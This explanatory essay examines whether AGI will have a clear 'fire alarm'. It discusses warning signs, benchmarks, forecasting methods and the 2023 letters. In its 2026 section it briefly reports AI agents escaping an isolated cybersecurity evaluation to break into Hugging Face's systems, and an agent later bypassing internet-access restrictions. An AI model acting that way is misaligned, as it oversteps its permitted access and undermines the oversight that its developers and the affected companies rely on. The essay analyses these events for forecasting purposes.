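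Yudkowsky's examples are chess and Go. Before 1997, some people thought that beating the world chess champion would require progress towards general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue did it that year, mostly with methods that were of little use for anything else. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top Go player in 2016, Yudkowsky thought the win was a stronger sign of progress towards general intelligence, because AlphaGo's methods were fairly general. But he couldn't prove this to someone who disagreed. He says we would need to watch a thousand Earths develop AI to learn whether a win at Go reliably comes ten years before AGI.

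This premise has held up best. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an explanatory article, notes that AI has now reached indicators people once proposed, but few observers took them as a sign that AGI was imminent. It adds that some people thought ChatGPT's release had some features of an alarm, since it raised public awareness of AI and more people began to work on AI safety. The significance of the Olympiad gold medals was just as open to dispute. Christiano had planned to raise his forecast substantially after such a result, while Epoch AI thought we hadn't learned much from the medals.

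### Do real fire alarms work that way?

In *Beyond fire alarms*, her reply to Yudkowsky, Grace questions the first premise. She takes no position on whether AGI will have a fire alarm, but doubts that even fires have one in his sense. In Abrams's filmed rerun, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though a smoke alarm was sounding. In another filmed test, people who heard a fire alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, then moved quickly when a person in a vest told them to leave. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in 1979, all in the restaurant, where some diners had wanted to finish their meals. Grace isn't sure how well that explains the deaths.

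She also asks what an alarm could make common knowledge. Most alarms are false, so it can't be that there is a fire. It could be that there is a small chance of one, but hardly anyone knows how large that chance is, let alone what everyone else thinks it is. It could be that leaving is the right thing to do, but common knowledge would require people to be certain that everyone sees it that way, and they know that others sometimes ignore alarms.

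Grace thinks alarms mostly work in more ordinary ways. They wake people up, alert those who can't see the fire, and make enough noise that staying is unpleasant. Schools and dormitories may also have rules against staying, which someone could write calmly in advance without looking scared. An alarm also gives a cautious person something to point to besides the smoke she thinks she smells. Evidence about AI can give people something to point to as well. It's easier to ask a colleague whether he has seen what GPT-3 can do than to tell him that AI seems frightening.

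She doubts that fear of looking afraid is the main obstacle, because people also hesitate to do things that wouldn't make them look scared. They find it hard to wear a cape in public, to correct a professor's equation in front of a class, or (she expects) to walk out of a quiet room because banknotes are falling outside the window. She calls people "groupstruck" when the presence of others holds them back. One possible reason is that leaving feels like asking the others to follow, which is humiliating if nobody does. To distinguish this from shame about fear, she suggests imagining that you tell the room you are going outside because you are an unreasonably cautious person. Saying this should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear, but easier if they are worried about seeming to lead the group. Her intuition is that it would make leaving easier, but she doesn't report that anyone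 has run the test.

Grace also points out that the groups may not have been mistaken, since there was no fire in the experiment and people on their own may be too jumpy. Many people loudly express fears based on little evidence, particularly when a fear is associated with one political side and its members approve of those who share it. She thinks there is somewhat more social pressure against caution than for it, but not enough to paralyse people.

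A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* accepted that alarms are rare but thought this supported Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that common knowledge takes a lot of effort to create, so we shouldn't expect it for a risk unless someone has made that effort. Grace has the better account of how alarms work, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only the weaker premise that many people wait to act until they see others act. The experiments support this premise whichever explanation is right.

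### How concern spreads without an alarm

In Grace's experience, people who smell smoke usually speak up rather than sit in silence. One asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and says yes, and a third gets up to look. Each remark is casual enough that nobody is embarrassed if the smell turns out to be burnt toast.

She thinks societies have often dealt with risks in this way. In 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that there was strong evidence of damage to the ozone layer, and several countries banned the chemicals responsible. A smaller group of scientists was already worried about these chemicals. Concern about recombinant DNA began with a few people and grew into the Asilomar conference of 1975, though other scientists objected until the end.

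The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) explains how this can work or fail. Suppose ten people are in a smoky room, and each will leave once a certain number of others have left. Their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The first person leaves, which prompts the second to leave, and so on until the room is empty. If the second person's threshold were 2 instead of 1, the first person would leave and nobody would follow, although the two groups are almost equally worried.

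People in this example only need to see who leaves, so they can act without common knowledge or decisive evidence. If slightly thicker smoke lowers everyone's threshold by one, the second group leaves too. So accumulating evidence can move people without an alarm, as Grace says. But it may have no visible effect for a long time and then move people all at once, and nobody can predict when from how calm the room looks.

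The main question is whether people will coordinate to act soon enough. They had years to argue about ozone depletion and recombinant DNA. Grace admits in a footnote that she suspects the coordinated moment to act on AI will come too late.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major lab paused, and Musk announced a new AI company that July.

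In May, the Center for AI Safety published *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this statement too, along with Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

It's hard to say how much the letters changed beliefs. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, but millions of people also tried ChatGPT in those months. The May statement did more for common knowledge. Yudkowsky had predicted that heads of major research groups would still be calling such fears foolish just before AGI. Some still did, but three of the most important had publicly said the opposite,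 and everyone in the field knew it. Grace had suggested in 2021 that an endorsement by someone like Stephen Hawking was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because the endorser takes responsibility for the judgement and others can cite them.

People could now talk about extinction without embarrassment, but the statement didn't say what anyone should do or commit them to any particular response. Governments held a summit at Bletchley Park in November, and Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes. President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests, but the order was easy to reverse, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

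### The summer and autumn of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was plainly a warning shot, and it led to action. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and a US senator opened an investigation.

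People disagreed about what the break-in showed. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, objected to calling it a loss of control. If OpenAI lost control of its agents, the break-in is evidence of what capable AI may do when it has the chance. If the company failed to secure a test of hacking skills, the break-in is mostly evidence about its engineering, and better security is the obvious remedy. Both could be true. Everyone knew that the break-in had happened, but people could still argue about what it meant, so it wasn't a fire alarm. OpenAI didn't have to settle that argument before it paused.

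Employees of the companies also raised concerns, in a letter and by resigning. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which makes it hard to accuse him of marketing. But his resignation is better evidence that he believed the warning than that he was right, since colleagues with similar information stayed. A letter from employees mainly helps with the problem of the ten researchers, because each of them learns who else is worried.

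On 12 September, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate on the pace of development, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that development needs to be paced and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

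The public call for a slowdown came closer to an alarm than the break-in had. A company head who wants to slow down may say nothing because he expects his rivals to race ahead. Now several rivals had publicly said they wanted to slow down, and each knew that the others had. But the people with the most power to enforce or undermine a slowdown hadn't accepted the need for one. Axios reported that Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, also refused to support the call. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on, so he has an obvious interest in fast development, though that doesn't make him wrong.

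Two weeks later, Trump and six companies, including Nvidia, signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord, described in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), is voluntary and has no legal force. People who disagreed about the danger could still agree on a modest precaution, though they had not agreed to slow down.

The forecasters in the previous section mostly responded to METR's report, not to the break-in or the essay. A break-in may frighten the public even if it provides little evidence about when AI will automate research. A forecaster may revise a timeline by three years after reading a redacted estimate of research speed that gives politicians nothing to act on. Yudkowsky's fire alarm would have to inform forecasts and also give the public and politicians a reason to act, which helps explain why nothing in 2026 qualified.

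### Is waiting a mistake?

Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who plans to start work on AI safety once the signs are clear will start too late. He borrows a comparison from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who says that if we detected alien ships that would land in thirty years, we would begin preparing now. Yudkowsky also proposes a test for people who say they are too uncertain to act. They imagine that they give AGI a 50% chance within some number of years, and that everyone else agrees with them and with the policy they have in mind. If they would then feel comfortable acting, uncertainty about the date wasn't the real reason for their hesitation.

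He adds that institutions that fail badly don't suddenly become competent after the next shock. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. In September it disclosed that an agent had again bypassed restrictions on its internet access, about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. But its second pause was much broader than its first, which suggests the company had learned something.

Grace agrees that people should correct for the social pressure against caution. But she warns against treating the absence of an alarm as a reason to act. Someone who has weighed the evidence and concluded that a risk is small shouldn't change their mind merely because no future signal will be decisive.

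The case against waiting is stronger if it doesn't depend on whether there will be a fire alarm. Suppose a safety measure takes three years to build, and the forecaster behind Forecast A, with her constant 6.7% yearly chance, wants the measure ready before the milestone arrives. If she starts today, she has a 19% chance of being too late. Waiting one year raises that to 24%, and waiting two raises it to 29%. She might still wait if she expects to learn enough to build something much better. But she can weigh that benefit now against five percentage points of extra risk a year, whether or not anyone else agrees with her forecast.

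## Why is it hard to name a telling capability in advance?

A capability is a good warning sign for AGI only if AI is much more likely to reach it when AGI is near than when AGI is far away. People have proposed playing chess, holding a conversation and proving a famous theorem as signs. AI can now do all three, but experts still disagree about how near AGI is.

### What a good signal needs

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance of AGI within three years. Call the futures in which it arrives by then near worlds, and the rest far worlds. She picks a signal that will appear within a year in 80% of near worlds and 20% of far worlds. If it appears, the likelihood ratio is 4, so her odds go from 1:9 to 4:9 and her probability rises to about 31%. She should still think she is more than twice as likely to be in a far world as in a near one. If the signal's chance of appearing in near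 worlds stayed at 80%, it would have to appear in only about 9% of far worlds to bring her to 50%, and in only about 1% to bring her to 90%.

Watching more signals can make the appearance of any one of them less informative. With ten independent signals of the same quality, at least one will appear in 89% of far worlds (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and in practically every near world, so seeing one should raise her probability only from 10% to 11%. She does much better if she decides beforehand to wait for at least five of the ten. That happens in 3% of far worlds and 99% of near ones, and would raise her probability to about 77%. But AI benchmarks aren't independent, because the same few models set most of the records. If all ten signals always appeared together, they would provide no more information than one, and seeing them all should raise her probability only to 31%.

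A signal also has to come early enough for people to respond, which makes it less reliable. An AI that does a laboratory's research without help would be an almost perfect sign that SAR is near because it would already be one, but it would give no warning. A sign that comes years earlier leaves time for progress to stall, so it will appear in more worlds where SAR is still far off.

Finally, people need to agree beforehand on what the signal would mean. Otherwise anyone who dislikes the conclusion can say afterwards, perhaps correctly, that the task turned out to be easy.

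### Chess, Go and conversation

AI has often succeeded at tasks without the general ability people thought those tasks required. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* cites Edgar Allan Poe's argument that no pure machine could cope with the unpredictability of chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue could only play chess, and it won mainly by examining about 200 million positions a second.

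Go has too many possible moves for that approach, so AlphaGo had to learn which positions were promising. Its successor, AlphaZero, taught itself chess, shogi and Go with a single method. This was a step towards generality, but only within board games, which have fixed rules and a clear winner. Today's chatbots came mostly from a different line of research, in which models learn to predict text. Companies later added reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo had also used, so the win at Go was an early sign of part of what was coming, but no one could use it to date AGI.

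In 1950, Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether they could pass for a person in a typed conversation. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a version of his test in which each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine, then said which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, the judges judged it to be the person 73% of the time, compared with 36% without that instruction. GPT-4.5 passed the test with the persona, but it still couldn't do most people's jobs.

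### From 2054 to 2026

Mathematics looked like a safer choice, because the best mathematicians had failed for decades to solve its famous open problems. The researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve one in about 2054. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) was more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute.

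Four claims then arrived within eleven weeks. The table gives their status according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. All the completed checks relied on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones.

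| Claim | Announced in 2026 by | Status in late November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Navier–Stokes: the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down if an outside force acts on it | OpenAI, 8 September | Clay says the problem has "apparently been settled" and is reviewing it. A Cambridge-led team found that the Lean proof differs from the written one, but thinks the Lean proof is probably sound |
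| Yang–Mills: the theory behind much of particle physics is mathematically consistent (half of the prize problem) | OpenAI, 26 October | Five outside physicists accepted it on 10 November after checking what the Lean code proves. OpenAI hasn't published the written proof |
| Riemann hypothesis, on how prime numbers are distributed | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, 20 November | Lean specialists certified it the next day |
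| Navier–Stokes: the equations can break down without any outside force | Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November | Nobody can check it fully until they release a missing data file |

The Riemann proof has had the most thorough check. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean code. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, confirmed with two separate tools that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and ran it through several independent proof checkers. Others have since shortened the proof to 300,000 lines or fewer, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*, and some leading mathematicians are starting to understand it.

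None of this yet meets Clay's rules, which require two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) also requires the system to operate independently, whereas Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right approach before it outpaced him. Someone who had chosen that question as her warning signal, with its median of December 2035, could therefore wait years for it to resolve. But if the Riemann proof stands, the wait that the survey put at almost thirty years took less than two.

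### Was Riemann the canary?

Some of the four results are better evidence of general ability than others. The physicist Edward Witten, quoted by Mint, says the Yang–Mills proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. So the proof needed a lot of skilled labour, but perhaps no deep new idea. Witten sees no such starting point for the other half of the problem and guesses that a solution is far off.

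In March, the mathematician Terence Tao said that solving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* recounts. He had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mathematicians can't yet say how much of the actual proof is new. Another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has also written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI. It has gaps, but if he can repair them, humans were closer to solving the problem than its reputation suggested.

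Yudkowsky had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. In a statement quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he argues that people could previously suspect AI of solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it, but that they no longer can. He expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", and fears that this includes improving AI.

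In *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, Snider (2026) accepts that timelines are short but sees no reason to be more pessimistic about the outcome. He considers it lucky that AI became superhuman at research before it could act on its own across the wider world. *Understanding AI* suggests the ability may not extend far beyond fields like mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky's signal met one requirement better than chess did, because he chose it in advance. But he hadn't persuaded others to accept it, so they are arguing about it now.

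### A test built to resist preparation

ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, designs tests that people find easy and machines can't easily prepare for. In its ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the aim as it plays. People can solve all the games. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that no leading model reached 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

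Part of the reason was the scoring, which squares the model's efficiency. An AI that needs ten times as many moves as a person gets 1% for a level, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. A model near the bottom of the scale can therefore improve a lot while its score barely changes, and then appear to improve suddenly.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, the software that controls a model's input and memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. In the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

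ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed in the standard harness, which also treats every company's models alike. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the previous OpenAI model had scored 7.8% in that harness, so Astra was a huge advance either way. The higher score is also defensible, since a person playing a game doesn't forget her reasoning after every move. But results from the same day would have crossed a 90% warning threshold in only one of the two harnesses.

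The organisers declined to call Astra AGI. They had said when they launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world mostly doesn't. But they had misjudged which human advantage would last. They expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even once it could solve the games, yet with the more generous harness, Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

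### How long is a month of work?

AI can be far better at one kind of task than at another that would take a person just as long. Greenblatt, for example, estimated that time horizons are about 20 times as long on easily checked software tasks as on METR's suite, and considered well over 100 times plausible. He based this on demonstrations and his own trials, not on a controlled measurement.

Redwood Research separates these tasks, on which a model can check its own work, from tasks that a company can grade during training but the model can't easily check as it goes. Greenblatt thinks models are much worse at the second group than the first, with a smaller further drop for tasks that are hard for anyone to check.

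In his trials, AI completed what looked like 3 to 12 months' worth of work on two software projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years. But on a research task that involved improving something already well optimised, it made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. It was poor at finding ideas and deciding which ones to pursue.

Now suppose everyone had agreed to treat "AI completes month-long tasks half the time" as a signal, with a month counted as 160 hours. If the time horizon on METR's suite is 12 hours, Greenblatt's estimates give:

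| Kind of task | Time horizon | Has the signal appeared? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas | 240 hours | Yes |
| METR's suite | 12 hours | No, 3.7 doublings to go |
| Tasks picked at random inside AI companies | 4 to 6 hours | No, about 5 doublings to go |

At one doubling every four months, people who agree about what each model can do could still disagree by at least 20 months about when the signal appeared. Naam's later figures for real work at AI companies suggest that the bottom row may be much too optimistic.

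### Do abilities appear without warning?

A signal gives little warning if the target ability can appear suddenly in the next model. Jason Wei and colleagues made this worry prominent in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. For example, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) could do almost no three-digit addition, but scores jumped at that size.

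Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to earn any credit, and its success on each step is independent:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance that all ten are right |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
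| 99% | 90% |

The left-hand column can rise steadily while the right-hand one stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, the sudden jumps became smooth curves. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

This shows that scores can jump without a jump in the underlying skill. The consequences can still be sudden, because one wrong step invalidates a proof, and a cyberattack that fails at the ninth step of ten does little damage. Partial credit also gives a warning only if someone knows which steps to grade, which is obvious for addition but not for running a research laboratory.

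Researchers have since tried to forecast scores on particular tasks. Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), trained smaller models specifically on a task, which makes the ability show up sooner, and extrapolated from the results. In their best cases, this predicted a jump in models trained with four times as much computing power. Epoch AI has estimated that training compute for leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, so the method would give at most about a year's warning. However, Lourie, Hu and Cho reported in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that performance improved in a simple, predictable way in only 39% of the cases they examined.

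### Abilities that turn up after release

Users may discover a capability months after a developer has tested and released the model. In 2022, Wei and other Google researchers raised the score of a model called PaLM on school mathematics problems from 18% to 57% without retraining it, by showing it examples with the reasoning written out. Tom Davidson and colleagues reviewed such techniques in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) and estimated that most of them helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold.

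ARC-AGI-3 provided a recent example before Astra. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two changes to how the company ran its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the history grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Nvidia later built a harness that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, according to The Next Web.

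"No model can do this" often means only that nobody has found a way to make one do it. But a higher score with better tools doesn't always show hidden ability, because the people who build the tools may put their own solution into them. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness made by hand for one ARC-AGI-3 game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Testing on tasks the toolmaker has never seen shows whether the ability came from the model or the solution came from the toolmaker.

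### Models that outsiders can't test

Companies may have models well ahead of anything the public can use. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, came from an unreleased model. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, its staff heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved. They set their new model to work on every open Millennium problem, partly because of these rumours and partly because of the model's much better performance. It had a solution to one of them about 88 hours after the first agents started. Even OpenAI may not have known a week earlier that its model could do this.

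The Yang–Mills proof also came from an unreleased model, as did the Riemann proof, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). METR's evidence of a speed-up at Anthropic relied partly on unreleased models too. If a signal normally comes a year before the target and the company keeps it private for four months, everyone else gets eight months' warning. Outsiders may also see a biased selection of results, since a company can announce its successes and not mention the problems its model failed to solve. To judge what one success means, a forecaster needs to know how many problems the model tried.

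### Who moved the goalposts?

Less than a week after the Riemann proof, another researcher told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI was incapable of genuine creativity, because no AI had independently come up with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026) says in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine* that people have never moved the goalposts so frantically.

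People often learn what a test measures only when a machine passes it. For example, Deep Blue showed that chess doesn't require general intelligence. Anyone who insisted in 1998 that AGI must be close, because people had once said chess required it, would have been wrong.

But a sceptic who learns this lesson also has to apply it to her earlier reasoning. Suppose she would put the chance of AGI within ten years at 30%, but has lowered it to 20% because AI can't prove major theorems. If AI then proves one, she has no good reason to stay at 20%. If she still believes that such proofs take something close to general intelligence, she should go well above 30%. If she decides that they don't, AI's earlier failures were never good evidence against AGI, and she should return to 30%.

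It also matters when people set their standards. ARC Prize said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so it wasn't changing its standard when it said the same after Astra got one. The record of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of the industry's claims, is more mixed. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said that the score wasn't proof of AGI and that he expected the model to do best where answers are easy to verify. The mathematical results that autumn fit this well. But Todd notes that when Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Mathematics is about as easy to verify as any subject, so his later expectation seems to have come at least partly from seeing AI succeed.

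The standard that Häggström's colleague proposed may still be a good one, since asking a fruitful question could take abilities that answering it doesn't. The colleague could make it more useful by saying now how far he would change his mind if an AI met it. Enthusiasts can change the standard after the fact too. OpenAI declared that the AGI era had begun based on Astra's 99.9% score, although the test's makers had ruled out that conclusion six months earlier.

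## Can an alarm be agreed before it is needed?

People can agree in advance on what will count as a signal, but binding anyone to act on it is harder. Researchers have tried mapping the abilities AI needs first, asking forecasters what would change their minds, and betting on whether specific conditions will be met by set dates. AI companies have gone further and written thresholds into their safety policies, with precautions attached. In 2026 Anthropic reached one of its thresholds, or came very close, and for nearly three months the public could rely only on the company's statement that it hadn't crossed it.

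### Canaries

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed watching for abilities that many other abilities depend on. They named these canaries after the birds that miners took underground because bad air affected them first. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask experts which milestones AI has to pass on the way to the target.
2. Ask which milestones depend on which, and draw an arrow from each ability to those it makes possible.
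3. Watch the abilities with the most outgoing arrows.

Suppose experts think an automated researcher has to plan long experiments, learn from its mistakes and keep track of a large project, and that all three require a good long-term memory. On a map with arrows from each ability to the ones that depend on it, memory would have three arrows, making it a better canary, or early warning sign, than the other abilities. Cremer and Whittlestone drew a map of this kind for high-level machine intelligence, using interviews with researchers about the limits of deep learning. Flexible memory was one of the candidate canaries they identified.

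A canary that hasn't appeared can reassure people only as far as they trust the map. Suppose a forecaster gives an automated researcher a 5% chance of arriving this year. According to the map, it can't arrive until at least a year after AI has a good memory, which AI doesn't have yet. If she is 80% sure of the map and would stay at 5% if the map were wrong, her forecast falls to 1%. It can't fall further unless she becomes surer of the map.

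Experts have been wrong before about which capabilities depend on others. Some thought chess required general intelligence, but Deep Blue mastered it without general intelligence. It can also be unclear whether the canary has appeared. For example, someone who had chosen memory as a canary would have to decide whether to count the memory that GPT-6 Astra got from its harness on ARC-AGI-3.

### Asking forecasters what would move them

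McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute tried a different approach in *Conditional Trees* (2024). An interviewer asks an expert which events in the next few years would most change her probability of some distant outcome. For each event, she estimates the chance that it will happen, and the probability she would give the outcome if it did and if it didn't. The events and their consequences form the branches of a tree.

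The researchers then rank the events by how much they expect each to move the forecast. Using the squared changes from Augenblick and Rabin's test, the expected movement from an event E is

P(E) × (p₁ − p)² + (1 − P(E)) × (p₀ − p)²

Here p is the current probability, p₁ is the probability if E happens and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. A consistent forecaster's p is the average of p₁ and p₀, weighted by their chances, so the formula simplifies to

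P(E) × (1 − P(E)) × (p₁ − p₀)².

An event scores well if nobody knows whether it will happen and the answer matters a lot. Here are three invented events for a forecaster who starts at 10%:

| Chance of the event | Forecast if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't | Expected squared movement | Expected movement in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 10.3% | 4% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 14% | 6% | 16 | 4 |
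| 2% | 50% | 9.2% | 33 | 1.6 |

The event with a 95% chance is a poor choice on either measure, because she already expects it. Which of the other two ranks higher depends on whether she squares the movement. Someone looking for an alarm may prefer the rare event that would take her to 50%. But that event will probably never happen, so someone who wants to keep learning would do better to watch the one with even odds.

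McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The average question due to resolve by 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. With only eight judges, the factor of nine is imprecise. It also depends on how much people say they would change their forecasts, and nobody has yet checked whether they do. Still, a forecaster who has written down "25% if this happens" can't easily say afterwards that the event was irrelevant.

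The Institute also used such questions to study why people disagree about AI risk. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI risk and some sceptical of it. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would bring their estimates closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The participants expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

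The two groups are therefore far from a shared alarm. A sceptic at 0.12% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to reach 20%, and few events before 2030 could provide evidence that strong. Both groups also put the chance of powerful AI arriving by 2100 at around 90%, so a signal that AGI is near would do little to settle their disagreement, which is mainly about what happens afterwards.

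### Putting money on it

A bet also requires people to state their conditions in advance, and the loser pays. In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Its author gave more than a 30% chance that dangerous systems were three to seven years away. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this was greatly overstated and responded in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022). They offered to bet up to $1,000, at even odds, that no more than one event on a list would happen by 1 January 2026. The list included a score above 90% on the MATH benchmark, a gold medal in a version of the Mathematical Olympiad for AI, a billion-dollar training run and a robot that could reliably do the dishes.

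Two people accepted the bet. Barnett conceded in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, but didn't ask Besiroglu to do the same. Barnett hadn't lost yet, but he thought he very probably would, and that if he won it would be on a technicality. By the deadline, AI had passed 90% on MATH, and OpenAI and Google had announced Olympiad gold medals. Someone determined not to pay could still have objected that the challenge named in the bet required proofs in a formal language.

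Suppose someone gave the short-timelines view a 30% chance, and thought two of the events had a 90% chance of happening by 2026 if that view was right and a 40% chance if it was wrong. The likelihood ratio is 2.25, so losing the bet should raise her probability for the view to about 49%. Anyone who agreed with Barnett's reading of GPT-4 could have made this large change almost three years early.

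Bets about a catastrophe itself are harder to arrange, because someone who bets on disaster can't spend the winnings. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Yudkowsky $100 upfront, which Yudkowsky must repay double, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 2030. Barnett and Besiroglu instead bet on earlier milestones, which again raises the question of how closely those milestones are related to the target.

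A bet also obliges the loser only to pay, not to act on the result. In 2025 Barnett and Besiroglu helped found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Someone persuaded that AI is coming sooner may decide to build it, so people can respond in opposite ways even to an alarm that everyone hears.

### Shown, or not ruled out?

Company thresholds do attach an action to a signal. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for cybersecurity. A model at the High level could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and OpenAI has to add safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, and OpenAI has to have safeguards in place while it is still developing such a model.

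A company can act when tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, or when tests can no longer rule that out. Suppose a capability score rises by 15 points a year, and the tests measure it with a standard error of 3 points. A company that waits until it is 95% sure the model has crossed the threshold will act when the measured score is about 5 points above it. A company that acts once it is no longer 95% sure the model is below the threshold will act when the score is about 5 points below it. The more cautious rule gives about eight months' more warning.

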